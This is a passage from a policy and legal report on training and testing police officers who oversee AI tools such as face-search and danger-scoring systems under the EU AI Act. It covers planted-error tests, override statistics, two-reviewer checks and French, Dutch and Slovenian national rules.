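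A force can select reviewers with a test that resembles the job. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* used two versions of a passport-checking task, each with its own set of 80 application photographs. A force could use one version to choose its reviewers and keep the other for later checks. A small-town force with four detectives has little choice of staff, but it could share reviewers with neighbouring forces. It could also combine several people's independent judgments, which Towler and colleagues list among the proven ways to improve accuracy. Being good with faces does not help in the control room, where the force needs people who listen well and are willing to disagree with the number the system gives them.

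Even a talented reviewer can perform badly under a heavy workload. Laboratory studies cited in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that, over a long session or under time pressure, people get worse at noticing that two photographs show different people. Barot reports that people with very little time to decide stick closely to an algorithm's suggestion. Eticas mentions a suggestion that Spanish officers may question VioGén less when they are busier.

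The vendor largely controls the interface, so a force has to request changes before buying. The most useful requests are a screen that hides the result at first and an override that takes no more clicks than an acceptance. Explanations are a less reliable aid, as the Dutch result suggests. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. They chose less accurately when the system was wrong but gave a simple, easily understood explanation.

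Software can also continue the training after the course. Airport X-ray scanners sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, then immediately show the screener whether they caught it. A face-search tool could test its users the same way with a planted list of results, provided that nobody can act on the list by mistake.

The sergeant has one day to train each officer. For the control room, she should spend most of it on practice calls with misleading scores. For the face-search tool, she could teach its errors and the override procedure in the morning, then test which officers can match faces in the afternoon.

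## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

After the training day, the sergeant has a sign-in sheet, the slides and a certificate for each officer. She should keep them, because Article 26(2) requires training as well as competence, and these records prove that the force provided the training. They are weak evidence of competence, because an officer can attend the whole day and still accept a lookalike as a match the following week.

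Bauer (2026) makes a similar point about Article 14 in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. An outsider can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but this is a poor guide to whether that person can overturn a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians read knee scans and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

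Asking officers how well they are doing is not much better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes flawed in hidden ways. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defects, and others misread the evidence of them. A detective who truthfully reports that he checks every match may likewise be checking the wrong things.

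EU aviation security law has a more useful definition of competency: "being able to demonstrate suitable knowledge and skills" (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*). To apply that standard, the sergeant has to watch her officers handle wrong results.

### From checklists to experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect tests to range from simple checklists to experiments. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that overseers know about automation bias and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers count how many wrong outputs they detect and correctly override. The table lists some options in between.

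| Test | What it can show | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether the course, the staff and the override button exist | An auditor's time | A force can tick every box while its officers accept every result |
| Questions to the officer | Whether she knows what a score means | Minutes per officer | She may know it and not apply it |
| Review of past decisions | How officers handled real cases | Hours or days per sample | Often nobody knows the right answer |
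| A set of prepared cases | How many errors each officer catches | Days to prepare, then a few hours per officer | Officers know it is a test |
| Planted errors in normal work | How many errors officers catch when they do not expect them | Software changes, safeguards and a supply of new cases | Results build up slowly, and officers may resent it |
| Controlled experiment | Whether a course or screen design makes a difference | Specialists and many participants | The result may not hold for another job |

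With a checklist, an auditor can find some failures with little effort and no further proof, such as a missing override button. But no checklist is complete, since an auditor can always add another item about skills or shift lengths. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best possible option.

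Experiments provide real evidence, but they require people trained in psychology or a similar field, and often several studies. It is unclear how often to repeat them, and whether to do so after a software update or a change of staff. They can also be unrealistic. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on oversight consists largely of conceptual work and controlled studies that use mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

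Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with experiments, using an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. In a police force, even a perfect checklist doesn't clearly show whether officers catch errors, so the sergeant should at least try testing them on a set of prepared cases.

Whichever test the sergeant chooses, she should decide what counts as a pass before she sees the results. Otherwise she will be tempted to set the pass mark where her officers pass. In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, expects organisations to write down the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The guidance does not bind forces in the EU, but the advice suits them too.

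### A test with planted errors

The most informative test a force can run itself is to slip known errors into ordinary work. The Dutch data protection authority, AP, in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), calls this mystery shopping and recommends repeating it. That document was a consultation draft on automated decisions under the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, and NL Digital Government reports that guidelines followed. For the face-search tool, the test could work like this:

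1. Prepare wrong outputs. A colleague outside the review team films volunteers who are not in the custody database, then runs their images through the tool. Every face on the resulting lists is wrong. She also prepares some lists that contain the right person, so that an officer cannot pass by rejecting everything.
2. Mix them into normal work. The lists appear in the usual queue with ordinary case numbers. If an officer accepts a planted match, the software holds it back so that nobody acts on it.
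3. Record the response. The software notes whether the officer accepted the match, how long the decision took and what reason the officer gave. It counts wrong matches accepted and correct matches rejected separately.
4. Give feedback and retrain. The officer learns the answer straight away, and the sergeant builds the next exercise around the errors the team missed.
5. Repeat the test with new cases, at fixed intervals and after every significant update.

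The planted errors should vary in difficulty. In a study reported in *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. A police force that plants only obvious mismatches, such as a woman of seventy for a teenage boy, will overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors.

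In the same study, experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, a small difference given how often they had noticed the errors. This is a reason to record what officers do as well as what they think, because a control-room officer who doubts a score but sends no car has not corrected the error.

Airport security already has legal rules for this kind of test. Under the European Commission's 2015 regulation, as it stood in January 2020, software that plants images of weapons in X-ray scans must not warn screeners and must store each person's results for at least 12 months. The national authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. If the software shows a complete image of a fictional bag, the same screener should not see it again within 12 months, which prevents screeners from passing the test by remembering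 the image.

Planting errors in the danger score needs more care, because a false 2 on a real call could lead to someone's death. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when this does not affect individuals or make operators perform worse. The sergeant should use actors on a training line, or recordings of old calls with altered scores. Officers will know the actors are part of an exercise, but they need not know which scores are wrong.

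To compare two rounds, the sergeant should retest everyone. If she retrains only the three officers with the lowest scores, they will probably do better next time even if the retraining was useless, because some of them were unlucky in the first round.

AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. It describes a trainer on the Polish system for sorting job seekers who told staff not to correct the categories, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. A force can reduce this risk by telling officers that it plants errors, but not when, and by using the first results only for training. Under Article 26(2), the force should not let an officer who keeps failing after retraining oversee that tool, but it can move the officer to other work without a disciplinary record.

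A test with planted errors also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for AI systems to find. The best single system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms or know how closely the planted errors resembled real ones. The test did not involve human reviewers, but people may well find missing information just as hard to notice.

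Police image searches have a version of this problem that Solarczyk Krausová, in *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*, calls "silent omission", in which the system fails to flag relevant footage and the officer has nothing to question. She recommends repeating searches in different ways and checking by hand a random sample of files in which the system found nothing. For face searches, the sergeant could also add volunteers' photos to a test copy of the database, search for them, and count how often the tool leaves them off its list. If it often misses them, officers need to know that an unsuccessful search does not clear a suspect.

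### Why override rates mislead

Counting how often officers overrule the system is much easier than measuring how many of its errors they catch. The EDPS lists both override frequency and the error detection rate as possible indicators. Override frequency alone can be misleading, because officers may overrule the system often and still miss many of its errors.

Take 1,000 danger scores, of which 50 are wrong. Officers overturn 50 scores, which looks ideal, but only 10 of those were wrong.

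| | Officers keep the score | Officers overturn it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score was right | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Score was wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The officers have left 40 errors in place and added 40 by overturning correct scores. This raises the number of errors from 50 to 80, so by this measure the force would have done better without review. Another team could have the same 5% override rate and be right in all 50 of its overrides.

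If every override either corrects a wrong score or replaces a right score with a wrong one, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are correct, and here only a fifth were. Setting officers a target for overrides would not help, because they could meet it by overturning scores at random.

The total of 80 does not show whether the review was worthwhile, because some errors are worse than others. Perhaps the 10 corrections all raised the score of someone in serious danger, while the 40 new errors sent patrols to callers who were safe. A force with enough patrols might accept that exchange. It therefore needs to count scores that are too low separately from scores that are too high.

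In practice, the sergeant would not know which 50 scores were wrong. If an officer raises a score, a patrol arrives and nothing happens, the sergeant cannot tell whether the officer was mistaken or the patrol prevented an attack. Planted errors avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows which scores are wrong.

Override rates are still useful as a prompt to look further, which is how the AP treats them. If one officer has not overturned a score in six months and her colleagues overturn one in twenty, someone should read her cases. A very high rate may point to a fault in the tool. The EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it works properly only with frequent human intervention.

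### Two people for each face match

Article 14(5) of the Act requires oversight measures for remote biometric identification to ensure that the deployer takes no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule covers a search that compares a burglar's CCTV image with custody photographs, but not the danger score.

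The second paragraph of Article 14(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from the two-person requirement where EU or national law considers that requirement disproportionate. A police chief who finds the second check too slow therefore cannot drop it without such a law. The Act does not specify whether the law must name particular situations, such as a search for a missing child, or may exempt all police searches at once.

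The exception removes only the two-person check. Articles 14(4) and 26(2) still apply, so the remaining reviewer needs the same training. As Solarczyk Krausová points out, the Law Enforcement Directive also generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone. Even so, a vendor that sells the same tool across the EU may require two reviewers in its instructions for use.

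To see how much the second reviewer helps, suppose a police force's facial recognition searches yield 480 leads in a year, of which 360 point to the right person and 120 to someone else. A reviewer accepts 95% of the correct leads and 30% of the false ones. These figures and the variations in the table are invented.

| Arrangement | Correct leads accepted | False leads accepted | False share of accepted leads |
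|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 360 | 120 | 25% |
| One reviewer | 342 | 36 | 9.5% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must accept | 325 | 11 | 3.2% |
| The same, but half the false leads are close lookalikes | 325 | 16 | 4.6% |
| Second reviewer sees that the first accepted | 339 | 25 | 6.9% |
| Three independent reviewers, two must accept | 357 | 26 | 6.8% |

One reviewer accepts 378 leads, of which 36 are false. If a second reviewer judges independently, a false lead gets through only when both wrongly accept it, which happens 9% of the time (30% of 30%). Together they accept 336 leads, of which about 11 are false. They also lose about 17 more correct leads than one reviewer would, because either can wrongly reject one.

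If a legislature dropped the check, this force would therefore have about 25 more false leads a year, any of which could send officers to an innocent person's home. It would also keep 17 more correct leads and save the second reviewer 40 hours a year, at five minutes for each of the 480 leads. That is a modest amount of time for an ordinary burglary unit, but even a five-minute delay may matter when a child is missing.

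The calculation depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, which is never quite true, because some wrong faces look similar enough that almost anyone would accept them. If each reviewer accepts half of the 60 closest lookalikes and a tenth of the other 60 false leads, the average is still 30%, but both reviewers now accept about 16 of the same false leads.

The benefit shrinks further if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. In the fifth row, a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has accepted a lead accepts 99% of the correct leads and 70% of the false ones. The second reviewer therefore removes only about 11 of the 36 false leads, compared with 25 without seeing the verdict.

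The word "separately" in Article 14(5) suggests that each reviewer should make their own judgement, but the Act does not expressly forbid the second reviewer from seeing the first's answer. Under Recital 73, it could be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. A second reviewer who clicks "confirm" ten seconds after the first might therefore formally meet the requirement.

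If the second reviewer receives only leads that the first has accepted, she can infer the first reviewer's verdict. To hide it, the force should send her all the leads, or at least mix in some that the first reviewer rejected. In the example, sending all 480 leads instead of 378 adds eight and a half hours of work a year.

For cases where the two reviewers disagree, the EDPS recommends a documented tie-breaker, along with a record of how often reviewers agree. If a third reviewer settles every disagreement, the force recovers most of the lost correct leads but accepts about 26 false ones, more than twice as many as when both reviewers must agree. This may still satisfy the wording of Article 14(5), since two people have confirmed each match. It seems better to use a third opinion to decide whether to look for more evidence, and to leave the disputed match unconfirmed meanwhile.

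### How many planted matches are enough?

A force that wants to do this calculation for its own reviewers has to replace the invented 30% with a measured figure. The usual formula for the number of test cases is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where *p* is the expected acceptance rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an expected rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 81 planted false matches. A margin of 5 points requires about 323.

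A handful of cases gives only a rough estimate of an officer's error rate. If she accepts three false matches out of ten, her true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 30% to 20% after retraining, the sergeant would need roughly 290 planted matches before the retraining and another 290 afterwards.

Those numbers are valid only if each judgement is independent. Showing the same eight lists to ten officers produces 80 answers, but two unusually hard lists would distort the results for all ten officers. The sergeant needs many different lists as well as many answers.

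At one planted match a week, an officer would take more than a year and a half to see 81. A prepared set of 81 false matches and 81 correct ones would take 2 hours and 42 minutes, at a minute each. But officers who know that half the matches are wrong will be more suspicious than usual. In real work, the EDPS notes, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. The two methods work well together, with a prepared set before an officer's first shift and planted matches from then on.

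### What a small force can do

A town with four detectives and thirty face searches a year cannot plant 81 false matches in its normal work, but it can give each detective 21 prepared cases, 84 in all. That is enough to estimate roughly how often the team catches false matches on average, though not how often any one detective does.

Ten cases per person can still reveal a serious problem. A detective who accepts 30% of false matches in the long run would accept six or more out of ten only about 5% of the time, so someone who does that probably needs retraining. A perfect result is less conclusive, because a detective who rejects all ten false matches could have a long-run acceptance rate of up to about 26%.

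With so few searches, the force could also have someone re-examine every one. For larger volumes, the EDPS gives 10% of the logs as an example sampling rate and recommends including different outcomes, such as positive and negative. The re-examination should cover rejected matches and searches that found nothing, and the person doing it should not see the original decision. This check comes too late to prevent the original mistake, but it may uncover it before a trial.

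Neighbouring forces can share a bank of test cases and pool their results. They can also provide each other's second reviewer, since recital 73 allows the two people to come from different organisations. An outside reviewer may be the better choice, because they haven't heard the local investigators' theory of the case. A force that does only a few searches a year could leave them to a national unit whose reviewers get regular practice.

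National authorities could take over much of the testing, as they already do in aviation. Since 1 January 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required people who operate X-ray equipment in aviation security to pass a standardised image interpretation test to obtain or renew their certification. The authority runs the test itself or appoints a body independent of the screeners' employers and instructors to run it. Screeners who do not pass recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their security entitlements. The AI Act does not require a similar test for detectives who confirm face matches, but Article 26(2) does not prevent a ministry from offering police forces a common one.

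## What member states may add and what they have done

The AI Act does not specify how much training a reviewer of face matches needs, so a ministry may want to set a requirement in national law. Suppose it drafts a bill that requires reviewers to complete 20 hours of training and pass a test on prepared cases before they review any match. Because the Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, the ministry's lawyers must first establish whether a state may add to it.

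### The argument that the Act leaves no room

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the internal market. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that the EU feared member states would adopt their own AI rules and split the market. In her view, the Act therefore prevents national restrictions on AI unless it explicitly authorises them. Recital 1 uses almost the same wording and covers the use of AI systems as well as their development and marketing.

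Applied to the ministry's bill, the argument runs as follows:

1. The Act lays down uniform conditions for using high-risk systems, including who may oversee them.
2. A state may add to those conditions only where the Act expressly allows it.
3. The bill adds a condition, because a force whose reviewers became competent in ten hours could not use its face-search tool.
4. The Act expressly allows stricter national laws on some subjects, such as biometric searches and workers' rights, but Article 26(2) contains no such permission.
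5. The state therefore may not add the condition.

The contrast in step 4 is awkward for the ministry because the legislators evidently knew how to leave room for national law but did not do so in the paragraph on training.

Step 2 is weaker because it depends on recital 1, and a recital cannot create a prohibition that the articles do not contain. Recital 9 also qualifies this step. Under that recital, the duties of providers and deployers apply without prejudice to national laws that limit the use of AI, if those laws fall outside the Act's scope or pursue other legitimate public interests. Its examples are labour law and the protection of minors, insofar as they are not specific to AI.

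This helps a state that requires every detective to qualify in identification evidence, whether or not they use software. It helps the ministry less, because the ministry's bill is about AI and protects people from wrongful arrest, which is close to the Act's purpose of protecting fundamental rights.

### What the states can say in reply

Article 26(3) is the most obvious reply. In the European Commission's text, the duties to follow the instructions for use and assign suitable overseers are "without prejudice to other deployer obligations under Union or national law". A national duty to train reviewers for 20 hours is such an obligation. But an opponent could answer that the paragraph preserves only duties that are otherwise valid, and that "other" means duties on different subjects, such as keeping police files. The paragraph makes it hard to argue that Article 26 lists everything deployers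 must do, though it does not clearly authorise a member state to redefine "necessary training".

Article 2(11) allows national laws that are more favourable to workers in protecting their rights when employers use AI. A right to paid training time, or to refuse oversight duty without that training time, could qualify. An exam that officers must pass to keep their posts is harder to describe as favourable to them, and the ministry's main aim is to protect suspects. The provision can therefore support part of a training law but probably not all of it.

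Data protection law gives member states a stronger legal basis for requiring training. Article 1(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data, lets them provide stronger safeguards than the directive requires. Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, leaves that directive unaffected apart from two specific exceptions, neither of which concerns training. Searching for a face and scoring the danger to a caller both involve processing personal data, so a state can present reviewer training as a safeguard for the people whose data the police process.

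The AP cites an administrative ruling in which an Austrian court held that data protection law requires an organisation to train and instruct the people who assess an algorithm's results, so that they do not adopt those results uncritically. The court did not interpret the AI Act, but its ruling supports the view that data protection law can require training alongside the Act.

Member states can also point out that police officers are their own staff. Article 72 TFEU leaves the states responsible for maintaining law and order, and an interior minister who orders a course for the national police is acting largely as an employer. The order decides only which officers will use face-search software, and vendors can still sell it. Article 26(3) of the AI Act also protects a deployer's freedom to organise its resources. This argument is less convincing for a law that binds municipal forces or private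 companies, because the state is then regulating other deployers.

No court seems to have decided how far the Act limits national training rules. On balance, the states have the better case when those rules cover police officers. The risk of fragmenting the market is a good reason for a state not to set its own technical requirements for software, but it has little to do with how many hours of training a detective receives.

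### Three possible national rules

A compulsory course for officers who review face matches is the safest of the rules a ministry might consider, because it concerns police training, protects personal data and excludes no product. The ministry should still avoid stating in the rule that anyone who completes the course is competent under Article 26(2), because national law cannot lower the EU requirement.

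A state certificate for overseers is also defensible if it covers only the police. It is harder to defend if the state demands it from everyone who oversees a high-risk system, including bank staff and recruiters, because that would be a general national condition on the use of AI, which recital 1 is meant to prevent. The ministry would also have to decide how to treat qualifications from elsewhere. If a small police force borrows its second reviewer from across the border, a certificate available only from the home state's academy would exclude a person who may be better at the job. The ministry could avoid this by accepting equivalent training or letting the visitor take the test.

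A rule that requires a certificate tied to one product is the most likely to fail. Suppose the law allows only holders of vendor A's certificate to review face matches. A police force that wants vendor B's tool would have to send its officers on a course for software it does not own, and vendor B could reasonably complain that the state has closed the market. EU procurement law also generally forbids public buyers to specify a particular make. The ministry can achieve its legitimate aim by instead requiring officers to train on whichever system they will oversee. A force that has bought vendor A's tool may then insist on vendor A's course.

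### Biometrics, where the Act invites national law

Articles 5(5) and 26(10) both expressly allow member states to adopt more restrictive laws on the use of remote biometric identification, so the ministry does not need to rely on recital 9 or Article 26(3) alone. On an ordinary reading, a law that lets only tested reviewers confirm a face match is a more restrictive law of this kind, so it fits the exception in recital 1 for restrictions that the Act explicitly authorises.

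The legal basis also differs. According to Recital 3, certain rules on police use of biometrics rest on Article 16 TFEU, which concerns data protection, rather than on the internal market, so the argument for keeping rules uniform across the market is weaker there. A ministry that wants to start with one compulsory test should probably start with face searches, because its permission to add a test is clearest there and the wide variation in reviewers' accuracy is a strong practical reason for one.

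The Act treats live identification and later searches differently. In live identification, cameras compare people with a police watchlist as they walk past. A later search uses existing material, such as CCTV footage of a burglary the night before.

| | Live identification in public places (Article 5) | Later search (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Position without a specific national law | Banned for law enforcement | The Act does not ban it, but police need a legal basis |
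| Permitted aims | Finding certain victims and missing people; preventing specific threats to life or terrorist attacks; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | A search linked to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person |
| Who authorises it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court, or an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review |
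| Latest time to ask | Before use; within 24 hours in urgent cases | Before use, or without undue delay and within 48 hours |
| If the authority refuses | Police stop and delete the data and results | Police stop and delete the personal data linked to the use |
| Reporting | Notice of each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities | A record in the police file and an annual report to both authorities |
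| When the rule starts to apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 for new systems |

A member state must pass a law before its police may use real-time biometric identification. *The exceptions and challenges of the EU AI Act*, published by HSD, a Dutch network of security organisations, lists options that include adopting the Act's exceptions, tightening them or banning the practice. A state may also allow the practice for only some of the permitted aims, such as the search for abducted children.

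If a member state legislates to allow live biometric identification, Article 5(5) requires detailed national rules on how police request authorisation, how they use it and who supervises them. Those rules could include a training requirement. For example, each request could have to name the reviewers and confirm that they have passed a test, so that a judge can refuse a search that nobody is qualified to check. Such a requirement is at least as important for live identification as for later searches, because officers may have only seconds to compare a face on a screen with a person walking past.

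For later searches, Article 26(10) requires authorisation when police make a targeted search for a person suspected or convicted of an offence. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Detectives therefore need no authorisation under this paragraph to identify an unknown burglar filmed breaking a window, but they do need it to run the face of a man they already suspect through footage from across the city.

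A state can close that gap. It could require authorisation for every search, reserve the decision for judges or limit searches to serious crimes. It could also require the annual report to include figures on reviewers, which Article 26(10) does not prescribe. Useful figures would include how many matches the first reviewer accepted, how many the second rejected, and how many planted errors both missed. The exception for sensitive operational data does not seem to prevent reporting these totals.

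The other choice allows member states to reduce protection. Under the exception to Article 14(5), a state may provide by law that requiring a second reviewer is disproportionate in police or border work. Keeping the second check requires no legislation. A state that wants to act quickly in missing-child cases could limit the exception to those cases and, in all others, require the two reviewers to work without seeing each other's answers.

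HSD welcomes the exceptions for live identification and argues that targeted use can avoid stop-and-search based on race or ethnicity. That benefit depends on the software and the reviewers. An officer who accepts a poor match will still stop the wrong person, and HSD gives no figures showing that such stops would fall.

The Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, writing for EDRi, calls the distinction between live and later identification arbitrary, because police could use recordings to identify people at a protest even if they suspect no crime. This overstates what the Act permits, since Article 26(10) forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person. The group's concern is more persuasive about minor offences. One broken window at a demonstration is a link to a crime, and the Act leaves the police, and later perhaps a court, to decide how many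 faces that justifies searching.

Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from EU justice policy. Under recitals 40 and 41, this means that the biometric rules in Article 5 and Article 26(10) do not bind them in the same way in police and criminal justice work. The opt-outs do not cover Article 26(2), so the Garda Síochána will still need trained overseers for its high-risk tools.

A state that permits live identification must notify the Commission of its rules within 30 days of adopting them. Article 5 does not require the Commission to publish a running list of those laws. A police force that wants to work with a neighbouring state therefore has to check that state's legislation on live identification, later searches and the second reviewer.

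Article 10 of France's 2023 law on the Paris Olympics, which predates the Act, allowed software to analyse security camera images but banned biometrics and facial recognition in that scheme. The ban does not settle how French police may use facial recognition searches in other investigations. The law is more informative about training.

### France makes access depend on training

The Olympics law let police and transport operators test software that scans live camera images for eight kinds of event, including abandoned objects, crowd surges and people entering closed areas. The software alerts a person, who decides what to do. Much of this probably falls outside Annex III, since a program that detects an abandoned suitcase does not assess anyone. The scheme is still a useful precedent because French law required training for people who act on an AI system's alerts.

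The law required a decree to set the conditions for accrediting and training staff with access to the alerts, according to a table of implementing measures from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Decree 2023-828 followed on 28 August 2023. Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation, explains that Article 15 of the decree allows accreditation only after training in data protection and in how the tool works and is used. It covers named staff of the police, gendarmerie, fire services and municipal police, and of the security services of the rail company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP.

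The evaluation also describes the training these organisations gave:

| Organisation | Training on the tool | Data protection and ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Paris police | Two hours on setting up the alerts and keeping event logs | Earlier general training on data protection and IT security; no specific course on civil liberties or ethics |
| SNCF | Two hours on the background and the tool | Two hours on data protection and IT security, and two on ethics |
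| RATP | About one hour | Additional training on data protection |
| City of Cannes | One day at each event | A reminder from the supplier, with more from the head of the camera centre |

Training on the tool under the same decree thus ranged from about an hour to a full day. The decree required SNCF's first two modules, and the company added the ethics module voluntarily. The Paris police told the committee that every officer's basic training covered civil liberties and ethics. That may be true, but officers cannot learn from basic training which of this software's alerts are unreliable.

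The committee judged the software broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions and wrong-way movement, but very poor at detecting fires and people who had fallen. An operator who knew this would keep looking for smoke even when the software raised no alert. The suppliers taught the first operators, who then taught their colleagues. This saves money, but suppliers have little reason to dwell on their products' weaknesses, so a state that adopts the French model would do well to require training to cover known failures.

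The law required a trial of the software under realistic conditions and a validation report, but the training condition in Article 15, as the committee quotes it, includes no minimum hours and no examination. The committee also complained that the organisations rarely measured missed events, although it had repeatedly asked for checks on samples. The evaluation therefore does not show whether the day of training in Cannes produced better operators than the hour at RATP.

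A separate French rule covers access to ordinary camera recordings. vLex's *Article L255-1* reproduces a version of the Internal Security Code under which a decree must set requirements for training and for regularly updating knowledge of data protection. Staff must meet these requirements before they gain access. Making a refresher a condition of access is worth copying, but anyone copying the wording should compare it with the current code, because the 2023 law also amended that article.

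The software scheme was originally due to end on 31 March 2025. A bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics provided for extending it to the end of 2027, and the committee examining the bill rejected *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), which would have ended it a year earlier. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale sought to extend the scheme to 31 December 2030 by replacing the year 2027 in the existing law, which suggests that the earlier extension had passed. A training rule that exists only within a temporary scheme lapses with it, so a state that wants lasting requirements for overseers should set them outside that scheme.

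### The Netherlands relies on guidance

The Netherlands has no single law on AI in criminal proceedings, and the AI Act is the main framework, according to AI Justice Atlas' *Netherlands*, an Oxford University overview. The most detailed Dutch text on training people to review algorithms is the data protection authority's guidance on human intervention. The authority published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

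The AP's consultation draft lists more training topics than the French decree. Reviewers should learn which inputs matter most, how the result changes when an input changes, and which groups the algorithm may flag more often. They should also know when to ask the person concerned for more information and how the request may affect them. The AP wants the course to tell reviewers explicitly that they can reject a result without suffering for it. It also warns against teaching reviewers to adjust decisions to suit the organisation's interests.

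That last point matters to a police force under pressure to solve burglaries. An instructor who praises the team with the most identifications is teaching reviewers to accept doubtful face matches, even if the course also covers automation bias.

The AP described its draft guidance as a tool, not a checklist, and accepted that some parts would not suit every process. Digital Policy Alert therefore overstates the guidance when it writes that it "requires" various measures and "demands" comprehensive training. Guidance cannot create a new legal duty, but it can still affect a force in practice because the AP also supervises compliance with the data protection rules that the guidance explains.

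The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has also written a guide to general AI literacy, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025). It describes literacy as a continuous effort that should take account of people's roles and the context in which they work with AI. A police force can use the guide for its staff in general, but not as a substitute for oversight training.

AI Justice Atlas reports a stricter approach in Dutch legal education, where mandatory training modules are linked to access to judicial AI tools. A police force could set up its login system in a similar way, so that an officer's account for the face-search tool opens only after the officer passes a test and closes when a refresher is overdue.

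### How the national rules compare

Besides the national security protocol, the Slovenian campaign group Danes je nov dan wants tighter limits on biometrics, a precise authorisation procedure, a public register of government AI, and a system for monitoring AI tools and suspending any that violate rights. The published summary contains no proposal on training overseers. This leaves a gap in the group's own proposals, because someone has to recognise a violation before anyone can suspend the tool.

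| Rule or proposal | Binding? | Whom it covers | Content | Hours | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Decree 2023-828 | Yes | Staff with access to alerts in the camera scheme | Data protection; how the tool works and how to use it | None stated | None stated |
| Netherlands, guidance on human intervention | No | Organisations that use algorithms in decisions about people | Detailed suggestions | None | Suggests tests with planted errors |
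| Slovenia, campaigners' proposals | No | Mainly public bodies | No overseer training | None | None |

The table covers only some member states. It omits Italy, Germany, Spain and Ireland, which may also have training rules. A ministry looking for models should examine Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025, and its implementing decrees, as well as police and AI legislation in the other three countries.

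Together, the French and Dutch texts contain most of what the ministry needs. The French text denies access to untrained people as a sanction but includes little about what training should cover. The Dutch guidance supplies that content and a way to test it, though it has no sanction. Combining them would give a rule such as "no access without passing a test on the system's known errors", which neither text contains.

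### Statute, decree, police code or contract

A statute is the right place for decisions that affect people's rights or bind several organisations. The state needs a law to permit live identification or to drop the requirement for a second reviewer. A statute can also bind municipal forces that a minister cannot command, and defence lawyers and data protection authorities can object during the public debate, before parliament adopts the rule. But parliaments amend statutes slowly, so a statute is a poor place for details such as 14 hours of training on image quality.

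A ministerial decree is a good place to set the training subjects, the pass mark and the refresher interval, because the ministry can change it when evidence improves and the courts can still enforce it. The French decree names two broad subjects, which leaves each force to decide whether an hour of training is enough. A better decree would specify what an officer must be able to do and require someone outside the force to run the test.

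An internal police code can go into more detail, and the force can change it within days. It can require a detective to list a burglar's features before opening the search results, and specify which supervisor to call when the tool fails. It is also the least legally risky instrument, because the force is organising its own staff. But the chief who wrote the code can relax it when the unit is short of people, and if the code is secret, a defendant may never learn that the reviewer ignored it.

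The purchase contract is the only one of these instruments that can easily get a particular vendor to do more than the law requires. A police force can use it to obtain instructors, realistic test cases and notice of updates. A small town may have little bargaining power, but a national framework contract could secure the same terms for every force. The force still has its own duty under Article 26(2), and someone arrested after a false match normally cannot enforce the contract.

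This suggests moving the 20-hour requirement out of the bill. Parliament could require officers to pass an independent test before they may confirm a face match, and base that rule expressly on Article 26(10) and the Law Enforcement Directive. A decree could then set the test and the minimum hours of practice, and allow those hours to be raised or lowered once the first results show how many officers still accept the wrong face.

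## Intelligence services and other work outside the Act

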